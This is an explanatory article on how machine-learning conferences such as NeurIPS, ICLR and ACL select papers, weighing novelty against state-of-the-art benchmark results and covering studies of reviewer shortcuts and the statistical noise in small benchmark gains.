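# Rewarding new ideas or state-of-the-art results in machine-learning publishing

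## How machine-learning papers are selected

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that deals with programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers in the field publish mainly at large annual conferences, which select papers by peer review: other researchers read each submission and advise for or against it. People have long disagreed about which papers this process favours. Critics say that reviewers prefer papers reporting higher scores on standard tests, and that employers and universities reward the number of papers a researcher publishes, so a new idea that does not yet work well has a poor chance. They want conferences and journals to publish new ideas regardless of performance. Some answer that a measured improvement is the most dependable sign that an idea is valuable, while others say that conferences and journals should check only whether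 a paper's claims are sound.

### Why conferences count for more than journals

Machine-learning conferences review full-length papers and publish them in their proceedings, which researchers treat as final publication. Much of computer science works this way, whereas in most other sciences a conference talk previews work that is later published in a journal. The three most influential general machine-learning conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is similar in size but covers a broader field.

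Speed is a large part of the reason machine-learning researchers publish at conferences rather than in journals. Researchers who submitted to NeurIPS in early May 2026 received decisions on 24 September, and those accepted had a place at the December meeting. Journal review has no fixed end date and may involve several rounds of revision, and in this field a rival method can overtake a paper within months.

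Good journals such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* take papers all year round, but their authors still come to the conference for an audience. When NeurIPS (2026) announced its journal track, it listed 88 papers that journals had already accepted and that their authors would present at the conference for "increased visibility". About 26,400 people registered for the 2025 meeting, according to the NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet, compared with 3,852 ten years earlier.

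Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, which takes ordinary research papers, also grew, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The track accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). For 2026, ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, counted 9,112 accepted items in its overview *NeurIPS 2026* (2026), up 46% from 6,233 the year before. That count is not comparable with the 5,290 because it covers every track, including papers on datasets, position papers and the journal papers.

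A conference's acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) reported accepting 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. Authors had withdrawn 5,042 of those submissions, many presumably after seeing poor reviews. ICLR accepted about 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision.

### What acceptance is worth

Anyone can reach readers without a conference by posting a paper online as a preprint, and NeurIPS allows this before or during review. Conference acceptance is valuable to a career because it is a mark of approval that people outside the paper's narrow subject can recognise. Hiring committees and company laboratories use papers at the leading conferences to sort applicants. Many doctoral programmes expect a few such papers before a student graduates, and some formally require them. Grant panels look at the same lists of publications, often without time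 to read the papers.

Some countries have made the ranking official. *Conference Information*, a listing page for researchers deciding where to submit, lists NeurIPS as an A on the China Computer Federation's scale and an A1 on Qualis, Brazil's system for grading publication outlets. A university that uses such a list can credit a paper by its venue alone.

Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of peer review, nearly always unpaid. They are also the people with the most at stake. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year's number, and its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 members. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, nearly one for every paper, and its chairs acknowledged that recruiting on this scale brings in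 less experienced people and makes the process noisier.

### Benchmark, baseline and state of the art

In an invented example, a doctoral student and two colleagues write a paper about a new method for identifying birds in photographs. To show that it works, they use a benchmark, which is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule for comparing methods. Here the task is to name the species, the dataset is a public collection with 2,000 photographs set aside for testing, and the score is the percentage of those photographs that a program identifies correctly.

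A score of 91.8% means little by itself, so the student also reports baselines, which are existing methods used for comparison. An old, simple method gets 84.0%. The best published result on the benchmark, called the state of the art (SOTA), is 91.2%. The student's method beats it by 0.6 percentage points, or twelve photographs, and becomes the new state of the art.

### From submission to decision

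Suppose the student sends this paper to NeurIPS in 2026. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text, plus references, appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. Review is double-blind, so the paper must not reveal who wrote it and the reviewers stay anonymous. The student also picks a contribution type, which tells reviewers which standards to apply. The choices are General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility (for a risky idea with preliminary results) and Negative Results. NeurIPS expects most papers to fall under General.

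Organisers can reject a paper at this stage without assessing its merits, which is called a desk rejection. ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions for 2026, an unusually high number that it attributed partly to fake references generated by language models.

Next, reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and software uses the bids and other information to assign papers. It doesn't assign a paper to anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a recent co-author or a colleague at the same institution. In 2025 NeurIPS gave the bids less weight because some reviewers had used them to get assigned papers by people they were colluding with.

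NeurIPS (2026) then gave reviewers about four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, to review all ordinary submissions. Each reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses and rates its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 to 6 and a separate rating of their own confidence. An overall score of 5, "accept", is for a technically solid paper with a good-to-excellent evaluation and high potential value to at least one area of AI. A 6 requires "groundbreaking impact". Technical flaws or a weak evaluation are grounds for a 2, and well-known results for a 1.

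Every grade from 2 to 6 on this scale refers to the paper's evaluation, meaning the experiments that test its claims, though no grade mentions a record score. Reviewers have to judge what a good evaluation looks like, and those in a hurry can fall back on a quick rule such as "reject if not SOTA".

An area chair, a senior reviewer, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. NeurIPS had 1,663 area chairs in 2025, each handling about thirteen papers. Since 2026, area chairs have had to write a first summary, called the initial meta-review, before the authors reply. In it they indicate whether the paper is heading for rejection, needs clarification or is almost certain to be accepted. For papers that need clarification, they list the questions that matter and should be ready to accept the paper if the authors answer all of them. Under NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), area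 chairs who are late with this summary cannot see the reviews of their own submissions. NeurIPS also asks area chairs to correct for bias in the reviews, and reminds them that "new approaches can't initially yield state-of-the-art competitive results".

The student saw the reviews on 22 July and had five days to respond, with up to 10,000 characters for each review. If a reviewer wanted a comparison with another baseline, the student could run the experiment and report the number but could not upload a revised paper, and the decision would still be based on the original submission. A journal would more likely send the paper back for revision. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discussed the paper for a week, and the reviewers and area chair continued for another week without the authors. This exchange is less informative than it looks, because the NeurIPS chairs noticed in 2025 that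 some reviewers raised their scores just to end the back-and-forth, then kept silent or turned critical in private.

Finally, the area chair writes a meta-review and discusses the decisions with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs and takes the harder cases to the program chairs, who run the whole selection. Decisions usually follow the reviewers' scores, but not automatically. In 2025 many area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disagreed about, and often got them accepted. Others found serious faults that the reviewers had missed, and papers with high ratings were rejected. The chairs say that space in the venue had almost no effect on decisions, since they accepted comfortably fewer papers than it could hold. Two committees given the same paper may well decide differently.

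If NeurIPS rejects a paper, its authors can make the paper and its reviews public, but it will not count as a NeurIPS publication. More often they revise the paper and send it to the next conference, which is rarely more than a few months away.

Conferences have also begun to use language models in reviewing. For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one machine-written review alongside at least two from people. NeurIPS (2026) set up an experiment that randomly assigns participating reviewers, paper by paper, to work unaided or with one of two kinds of access to a language model.

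### Novelty, performance and soundness

Novelty is how far a paper's method, finding or question differs from earlier work. People who call for "more novelty" do not always mean the same one of these three.

The most familiar kind of new idea is a new method. A bird recogniser is new in this sense if, for example, it finds the beak and the wings first and compares them separately, and no earlier program did so. A paper can also report a new finding about old methods, without introducing a new program. It might show that five published recognisers identify ducks largely by the water in the background and fail when the duck is standing on a lawn. A third kind is a new question, such as whether a program can tell that a bird belongs to none of the species it has learned. If nobody has asked this before, there is no benchmark for it and so no record to beat. Requiring a state-of-the-art result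 therefore suits new methods on established tasks, but hardly makes sense for new findings about old methods or for new questions.

Performance is the score on the benchmark. Soundness is whether the paper's evidence and reasoning support its claims, regardless of how new or exciting those claims are. A paper can be strong in almost any combination of novelty, performance and soundness, as four more invented bird papers show.

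- **Longer training.** A team takes the method that holds the record, trains it for three times as long and reaches 92.5%. The experiments are careful and the claim is true, but the method is not new. Critics have papers like this in mind when they speak of SOTA-chasing, the publishing of record scores that add little of lasting value to the literature. (A defender could say that "longer training is enough" is itself a finding, so even this case is not quite clean.)
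- **A different principle.** A recogniser built unlike any before it gets 79%, worse than the old and simple baseline. The authors say so openly and show which kinds of photograph it handles well. The paper is new and sound, with poor performance.
- **The leaked test.** A new design scores 96%, but a third of the test photographs were also in the data it learned from. The idea may be original and the number is a record. The paper is unsound all the same, because the score does not show that the program can recognise birds it has not seen.
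- **The repeat.** A group runs the published methods again on fresh photographs and finds them in the same order as before. This is sound work, with neither a new idea nor a record.

Hardly anyone would knowingly publish the leaked test, but there are four main positions on what a venue should ask for beyond soundness.

Those who would reward novelty want the paper with the different principle published, because others cannot improve an idea they never see. Those who would reward performance prefer the paper with the longer training, because a better score on a shared test is evidence that does not depend on a reviewer's taste. Those who would require only soundness accept every paper except the one with the leaked test and let readers decide later what was important. Those who would judge each kind of paper by its own standard ask for a strong score if the authors claim a better method,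 a careful repeat if they claim to have checked earlier results, and a promising first demonstration if they offer an untried idea.

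## How reviewers come to favour benchmark gains

Critics who think conferences reward benchmark gains too much mostly blame reviewers' working conditions. They argue that reviewers with too many papers and too little time rely on quick rules, and that the results table is the easiest part of a machine-learning paper to check. They say authors foresee this and choose projects that will produce good benchmark results. There is some direct evidence about how reviewers behave, but much less about how authors do.

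### An easy substitute for a hard question

Much of the argument comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The main NLP conferences belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Each paper goes to three reviewers and a meta-reviewer, whose job resembles an area chair's. In *What is the purpose of ACL conferences*, Reiter (2026) says rising submissions have put the system under enormous strain, and he expects it to collapse unless it changes. Submissions to the general machine-learning conferences are rising too.

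In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) argue that reviewers face an impossible task as well as a heavy workload. A conference wants its reviewers to rank all submissions by merit so that it can accept roughly the top quarter, but there is no clear difference in merit at that cutoff. If a few papers are outstanding and most of the others are close in merit, the worst accepted paper is barely better than the best rejected one. Reviewers also have no common scale for comparing different kinds of work, such as a new dataset and a faster program.

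More reviewing effort doesn't necessarily help. In 2006 the organisers of SIGCOMM, a computer-networking conference, assigned up to nine extra reviewers to papers on which the first reviewers had disagreed. The extra reviewers were reportedly "nearly driven insane" by having to decide, for example, whether an incomplete evaluation was worse than a narrow range of uses.

People who face a question like this tend to swap it for an easier one without noticing. Rogers and Augenstein suspect that many reviewers stop asking how good a paper is and ask whether they can see an obvious way to improve it, or whether they would have made the same choices themselves. As a sign of this, they point to short papers, which contain fewer experiments and so leave more gaps to complain about. In 2020 EMNLP, one of the large NLP conferences, accepted 24.6% of long papers and 16.7% of short ones, and two other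 conferences had similar gaps. (Short papers may also be weaker on average, so the gap fits the idea without proving it.)

Reviewers can judge even more easily whether a paper beats the state of the art. In the invented bird example, a reviewer can see in a few seconds that 91.8% is more than 91.2%, but not whether the difference is more than luck. Judging the recogniser that works on a different principle and scores 79% takes far more effort, because the reviewer has to understand the principle, search for earlier attempts and guess whether anyone could make it work better. Rogers and Augenstein think that reviewers are especially likely to use a quick rule when an idea has no predecessors, and that majority voting makes matters worse because it favours papers nobody objects to.

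The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?* calls the resulting attitude "review-to-reject". An overloaded reviewer can move on after finding one reason for a low score, and the lack of a state-of-the-art result is quick to spot.

Rogers and Augenstein still expect an engineering paper to improve significantly on earlier methods, but they would count gains in efficiency or interpretability as well as in accuracy. They say reviewers use other shortcuts besides penalising papers that lack state-of-the-art results. Reviewers also mark papers down for clumsy English, unfashionable topics, simple methods or work on languages other than English, they argue, and go easy on well-known laboratories. They base these claims on psychology, earlier commentary and their own experience, and did not measure how often reviewers use each shortcut.

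Critics of SOTA-chasing argue that the review process also pushes authors towards benchmark gains. At a large conference, authors cannot count on a reviewer who knows their topic or sympathises with it, so they need an argument that works on anybody, such as a record score. Doctoral students also need projects that are likely to succeed at the next conference, and public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score, offer plenty of them. On this view, reviewers and authors are both responding sensibly to a bad process, and telling them to behave better will not change much.

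### What reviewers complain about

If reviewers rely on this rule, it should appear in their reviews. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, looked for "lazy thinking" in 684 reviews of 476 papers from ARR's 2022 reviewing. ARR's guidelines use the term for dismissing a paper on superficial grounds instead of analysing it. They list 14 kinds, including the complaint that the results do not surpass the latest state of the art.

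Purkayastha and colleagues first had GPT-4, a language model, pick out passages that might be lazy from the sections where reviewers listed weaknesses. It found 1,776, most of them a single sentence long. Three people checked 100 of these and found about a quarter unobjectionable. The check could not uncover lazy passages that GPT-4 had missed, because all 100 came from its selection.

Two doctoral students who had reviewed before then labelled passages by hand, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. They began with three trial rounds of 50 passages and improved their instructions after each one. Later, a new group of doctoral students labelled the same passages to test whether the instructions worked for people who had not written them. Purkayastha and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and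 1 when they always agree.

| Instructions | Kappa, original pair | Kappa, new group |
|---|---|---|
| ARR's 2022 guidelines | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| The same, extended with advice from EMNLP 2020 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| The extended version, with an example of each kind | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The last round used new passages, so some of the final improvement may come from easier material. Even 0.52 is only moderate agreement. In the first round, the students could usually tell when a passage was harmless but had trouble deciding which kind of lazy thinking a bad one contained. The categories overlap. For example, Purkayastha and colleagues use a reviewer's complaint that a paper "lacks technical novelty" to illustrate "the results are not surprising", although "not novel" is a separate category.

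The dataset contains 500 hand-labelled passages. The most common lazy complaint was a demand for extra experiments without a good reason, followed by complaints about lack of novelty and language errors. "Not SOTA" had its own label but was not in the top three. Purkayastha and colleagues plot how often each label occurs but do not state the figures.

They also trained a language model on the hand-labelled passages and had it label the remaining 1,276. "Not SOTA" and "not novel" were more frequent in this set, though demands for extra experiments were still the most common. This count is less reliable because the model had matched the human label on only 59% of the passages in the third trial round.

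Failure to set a record is therefore not the complaint reviewers write most often, at least in NLP. They may think it more often than they write it, because ARR's guidelines already said that record results are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a contribution. Some other complaints are related. One reviewer in the dataset asks for results on more datasets, and another label covers missing comparisons with the latest method. Both are demands for a fuller results table, though not for a record.

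Complaints about novelty are harder to fit into this account. A reviewer who calls a method "still useful but not very novel" is applying, however carelessly, the standard that critics of benchmark gains want. But the reviewer may have a narrow idea of novelty. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) points out that nearly every machine-learning conference asks for novel work, hardly any defines it, and people mostly take it to mean a new algorithm or model. By that definition, a paper showing that five existing bird-recognition models rely on the water in the background to identify ducks is not novel, and reviewers could reject it both for that and for not setting a benchmark record.

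The dataset contains only passages that already looked suspicious, so it cannot show how common lazy complaints are relative to careful ones, or whether any of them determined if a paper was accepted. Such heuristics made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews in 2023, according to *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023).

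Purkayastha and colleagues also tested whether pointing out lazy passages leads to better reviews. Two pairs of doctoral students rewrote the same 50 reviews with access to the papers. One pair worked from ARR's guidelines alone, while the other also saw labels showing which passages were lazy and in what way. Two researchers compared the rewritten versions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the reviews rewritten with labels won.

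| Quality compared | Against the original reviews | Against rewrites from guidelines alone |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 85% | 70% |
| Justified | 85% | 70% |
| Follows the guidelines | 90% | 75% |

Students who had only the guidelines often moved a complaint from the "weaknesses" section to the "comments" section, which softened it without supplying the missing reasons. People can evidently repair a careless review once someone has marked the careless passages. But four students rewriting other people's reviews are in a different position from a reviewer with many papers and a deadline. The comparison also covered only the quality of the text, and a better-argued review might still recommend rejection.

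### Novelty scores and decisions

ICLR's reviews give more direct evidence of whether judgements of novelty correlate with acceptance. On its 2022 and 2023 review forms, ICLR asked reviewers to rate each paper's "technical novelty and significance" separately from its "empirical novelty and significance". The technical rating is roughly about the method and the empirical one about the experimental findings.

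Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, took papers whose reviewers had closely agreed on technical novelty and selected the 100 with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest. ICLR had accepted 88 of the first hundred and rejected 99 of the second. In a similar sample based on empirical novelty, it had accepted 95 of the high-rated papers and rejected 99 of the low-rated ones. For comparison, ICLR accepted about 42% of all the papers from those two years in the data that Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) collected for *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*

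In these figures, papers that reviewers agreed were unoriginal had almost no chance of acceptance, which suggests that reviewers do not care only about record scores. But Liu and Zhai did not count how many of those papers reported a record, so the figures cannot show how often unoriginal papers were rejected despite one. Their selection also leaves out papers in the middle of the range and those on whose novelty reviewers clearly disagreed, where reviewers would have the most room to rely on a quick rule.

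The ratings may not measure novelty. A reviewer impressed by strong results may give a paper high ratings on every question, and one who has already decided to reject a paper may also rate it as unoriginal. ICLR made this more likely by asking reviewers to rate novelty and significance with a single number. If this happened, a high rating would show little more than that the reviewer liked the paper, so its acceptance would be unsurprising.

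Liu and Zhai favour this explanation, based on a test of eight automated systems that try to measure a paper's novelty. Seven barely agreed with the reviewers' ratings, with correlations from −0.20 to +0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. The eighth, RAG-Novelty, reached 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty. It prompts a language model to rate a paper from its title, its abstract and a summary of related earlier work.

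Liu and Zhai then replaced each summary with one from a different, randomly chosen paper. This should have badly disrupted a system that compared papers with their predecessors, but the correlations hardly changed (0.68 and 0.58). RAG-Novelty's scores were apparently based on the title and abstract alone. Given one paper that ICLR had accepted and one it had rejected, RAG-Novelty also scored the accepted one higher about 83% of the time. It probably wasn't recognising famous papers, because when Liu and Zhai showed two language models titles and abstracts from the sample, the models named ICLR as the venue for at most 2% of them. Liu and Zhai conclude that RAG-Novelty's scores and the reviewers' both reflected a paper's perceived overall quality.

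This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Liu and Zhai add that RAG-Novelty's agreement with the reviewers disappears among accepted papers, but 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the high-rated group, so their ratings varied too little to show much correlation. The seven systems that disagreed with the reviewers may be bad at measuring novelty. Liu and Zhai find that none of the systems they studied works well in all respects, and they accept that quality and novelty often occur together in real research. Separating the two would take an experiment in which some reviewers see an idea with strong results and others see the same idea with weak ones.

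### Fuller tables and fashionable topics

The mechanism also implies that a paper with more results to show should do better. Jung and colleagues assembled the reviews, discussions and decisions for 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. For the years with suitable ratings, they compared reviewers' scores with the number of tables, figures and equations in each paper, counting up to ten of each.

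| Item counted | Technical novelty (2022–23) | Empirical novelty (2022–23) | Contribution (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Figures | −0.06 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Equations | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

Papers with more tables received slightly higher scores for empirical novelty and contribution, and very slightly lower scores for technical novelty. These results, again correlations between rankings, are in the direction the critics would expect, but they are weak. A correlation of 0.10 means that the number of tables accounts for about 1% of the variation in how papers rank. With thousands of papers, even a correlation this weak is statistically significant, and Jung and colleagues describe their findings more strongly than the sizes warrant.

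The number of tables in a paper is also a poor measure of whether it reports a benchmark gain. A table can report a state-of-the-art result, a failed attempt or a careful comparison of old methods, and Jung and colleagues did not record which papers beat the state of the art. Papers with more tables may simply be more thorough. Theory papers often have few tables and may score well for technical novelty for unrelated reasons. ICLR accepted 44% of the papers that came with code, data or other supplementary material and 33% of those without. This difference is larger, but it may also have another cause, because careful, well-staffed groups are probably more likely both to release their code and to do good work.

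A paper's topic also seems to matter. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covers 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that acceptance rates differed by topic even among papers with the same average reviewer score. Among papers averaging about 5.0, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. The typical gap between two topics at that score was much smaller, about six percentage points in 2026.

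Some of this looks like fashion, which Rogers and Augenstein had listed among reviewers' shortcuts. Xu and colleagues compared ten fast-growing topics, such as test-time scaling (letting a model compute for longer before it answers), with ten older ones that were shrinking or growing slowly, such as semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image). In 2026 the new topics had an average acceptance rate of 32.5% and the older ones about 25%. Only a quarter of papers on image segmentation were accepted, although the field has had standard benchmarks for many years. One might expect a higher rate if a measurable gain on a familiar test were the surest way into a conference.

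This is weak evidence against the critics, because records are harder to set on a mature benchmark and some of the new topics, such as mathematical reasoning, also have active leaderboards. Xu and colleagues also could not tell whether the papers in different topics were equally good.

### What authors do in response

The last part of the account is that authors choose projects with the results table in mind. The usual evidence is how they describe their own work. In a 2022 study, Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited machine-learning papers and noted which qualities each paper's authors praised in their research. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that in an earlier version of the study, performance was the most common of these qualities, appearing in 87% of the papers.

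Novelty was also common. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), ranks it sixth among the values in these papers and building on past work second. Authors mostly claimed novelty for a method or a theoretical result, sometimes with the hedge "to the best of our knowledge". Birhane finds this unsurprising, since some novelty is an unwritten condition of acceptance. She thinks authors claim both novelty and a basis in past work to show that they meet the norms of their research community.

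The influential papers advertise performance and novelty together. Authors may do this to please reviewers, but other explanations fit equally well. Authors may sincerely value accuracy, or other researchers may prefer to cite methods that work. These papers passed review and then became popular with readers, so without a matching set of rejected papers, nobody can tell whether reviewers or readers cared about performance. The habit extends beyond machine learning. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), which builds on the work of Birhane and colleagues, lists ten values that are popular across computer science, including performance, novelty, efficiency, simplicity and openness.

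Gordon (2021) writes that many researchers present their work as a "SOTA score" paper to improve its chances, even when it would be better as a scientific investigation. This is one insider's impression, with no count behind it, and it concerns how work is presented. A student who has spent a year finding out why programs confuse ducks with ponds can add a record score to the abstract without changing the project. Critics worry more that the student will never take up the question.

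Advice on writing for reviewers does circulate. Jung and colleagues use their correlations to recommend that authors answer low scores with quick replies, concise writing, tables and equations, and support a borderline paper's claim to novelty with recent references. It is unknown how many authors follow such advice or whether it reaches them early enough to affect what they study. Reviewers' use of shortcuts is reasonably well documented, at least in NLP, but the claim that these shortcuts steer research towards benchmarks is an inference from the incentives. Authors also have other reasons to work on benchmarks, such as free data and a clear measure of success.

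An author who planned a project around reviewers' known habits would probably propose a method that looks new and test it on as many datasets as is practical. This is safer than only chasing a record, because reviewers complain more often about missing experiments and missing novelty than about results that fall short of a record.

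## What a higher benchmark score proves

Preferring record scores would do little harm if a higher score reliably meant a better method. People who want conferences to reward performance think it usually does, and there is good evidence for this in the field's history. Their opponents think most published gains are too small, and too easy to produce without improving the method, to be strong evidence of a better one. Both sides can be right, because the gains that changed the field were far larger than those in a typical results table.

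### The case for a shared test

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes benchmarks as a simple trick in which researchers may do whatever they like with the training data and only the results on the test data count. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the usual complaints, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and favour large companies, but argues that they worked anyway. Machine-learning researchers put test data on the internet for everyone to reuse, against statisticians' advice to lock it away, and the field still made progress.

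Before benchmarks, funders had little basis for judging progress in AI. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the shift to benchmarks through interviews, archives and publication data. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American defence research agency, DARPA, gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. Some of its managers could not assess the work they funded, and judged progress partly by how nervous the speakers looked at meetings. Researchers demonstrated programs that solved puzzles or moved simulated blocks, but these programs rarely worked on anything more complicated.

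In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would run their programs on recordings they had never heard, and the team that got the most words right would win the grant. All teams had to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical program that learns from recordings which sounds and words are likely to follow one another. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's. BBN won narrowly that year and decisively the next, against a larger field. The test was crude because it counted every word equally, but it took only two years to settle the argument over statistical models, which debate had failed to settle.

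Similarly, in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Neural networks were then out of fashion, partly because they were hard to train. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma, and that striking results on a benchmark everyone understood were needed to start changing minds.

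Neither winner was a new idea. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet as nearly identical in design to a network from 1989. Its designers had found a way to train it on graphics cards, which let them go from about 10,000 adjustable parameters to 60 million. A reviewer looking for a novel method might well have rejected both. The best argument for rewarding performance is probably that the score showed the value of ideas that experts had seen and dismissed. But the same history also supports rewarding new ideas, because somebody had to keep publishing on neural networks during the years when they didn't win.

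In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of recent AI research less to the winning methods than to three habits: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing on public challenges. These habits let a researcher repeat another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one part and see whether the score rises. Donoho suspects that other methods would have improved in much the same way if companies had invested as heavily in them, and says that a more explainable and cheaper design could have matched AlexNet's leap. This can't be tested, but if Donoho is right, AlexNet's record proved that neural networks beat everything else in the contest, not that they were the best approach available.

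Shared tests have also produced results outside computer science. Structural biologists hold a regular contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program effectively solved. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the resulting 2024 Nobel Prize the first for benchmark-driven research. Koch and Peterson point out, however, that biologists understand how a protein folds no better than before. AlphaFold's score proved only that its predictions were good, which is what the contest measures.

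Koch and Peterson credit benchmarks with the rise of deep learning and blame them for what they call a monoculture. A leaderboard that ranks methods by accuracy doesn't measure whether anyone can explain them or how much data they need. Early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave authors a reason to design methods that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots. If only a record counts, the safest project is a small change to the method that holds it. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning and the reliance on benchmarks reinforced each other, because deep networks are so opaque that people had few ways to judge them except by their scores. Researchers also had sound technical reasons to abandon other methods, which could not make such good use of graphics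 cards and huge datasets.

### Rankings hold up better than scores

A bird recogniser that gets 91.8% of the test photographs right may do much worse on photographs from another source, but it is more likely to keep its lead over other recognisers. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this with a dataset as large as ImageNet but drastically different in other ways. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Each design's improvement over earlier ones was also similar in size on the two datasets.

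Other researchers repeated the original procedures to make new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of tiny pictures. Accuracy dropped, but models that did better on the old test led by even more on the new one. If years of public use had only taught researchers to fit the old test, the better models should have lost their lead. Hardt's essay concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

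These studies covered landmark designs whose accuracy often differed by several points. They do not show that two methods half a point apart would keep their order, and many disputes about SOTA-chasing concern gains of that size. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that ideas should be the main unit of scientific value, in part because chance can outweigh a marginal gain on a leaderboard. The likelihood of that can be partly calculated.

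### How much of a gain is luck

Suppose a method would answer 90% of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and a benchmark tests it on 1,000 of them. If it gets each question right or wrong independently, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

About one time in twenty, the score will be below 88.1% or above 91.9%, purely because of which questions were in the test.

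Suppose that 20 teams each test a different method, that every method has a true accuracy of 90%, and that their errors are independent. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 91.8%. If one team tries 20 versions of its method on the test set and reports the best, its score will be inflated by the same amount.

This also makes the record an unfair standard for the next paper. A new method with a true accuracy of 91% is one point more accurate than the record holder, but its expected score is also 91%, which is below the record. A reviewer who requires state-of-the-art results would usually reject it.

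Assuming independent errors is pessimistic, however, because methods tested on the same questions tend to fail on the same hard ones, and an easy set of questions raises everybody's score. Only the questions that one method gets right and another gets wrong can change their order. If two equally good methods disagree on a fraction *d* of *n* questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(*d*/*n*). Two 90% methods with independent errors disagree on 18% of the questions, which gives a standard error of 1.34 points. If they disagree on only 4%, it falls to 0.63. If every pair of the 20 methods disagrees on only 4%, the winner looks about 0.8 points too good instead of 1.8.

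A paired comparison counts the questions that exactly one of the two methods gets right. The doctoral student's bird recogniser beat the old record by twelve photographs out of 2,000, but the number of photographs that only one method got right could be twelve or many more.

| | Methods that mostly agree | Methods that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new method is right | 16 photographs | 112 photographs |
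| Only the old method is right | 4 photographs | 100 photographs |
| Lead of the new method | 12 photographs | 12 photographs |
| Chance of a gap this large between equally good methods | about 1% | about 45% |

A results table would show 91.8% against 91.2% in both cases. A reader needs each method's answer to each photograph to tell the two cases apart. Pairing the answers also doesn't correct for selection, so if the student tried 20 versions and reported only the best, the 1% is too low.

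### Chance in training

The calculation so far treats each method as a finished program. Training the same method again produces a slightly different program, because the starting values and the order of the training examples are random. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these effects on five tasks involving images, language and molecules. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 training runs for each.

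Drawing a different sample of data changed the results most. The starting values and the order of the examples each generally caused less than half as much variance. The search for good hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, added about as much as the starting values. On the three classification tasks, the simple formula for the standard error roughly matched the variation from data sampling. Bouthillier and colleagues compared the total variation with the records listed on the website Papers with Code and found that a typical improvement was about the same size. Some records were probably real advances, but others improved on earlier results by no more than this variation.

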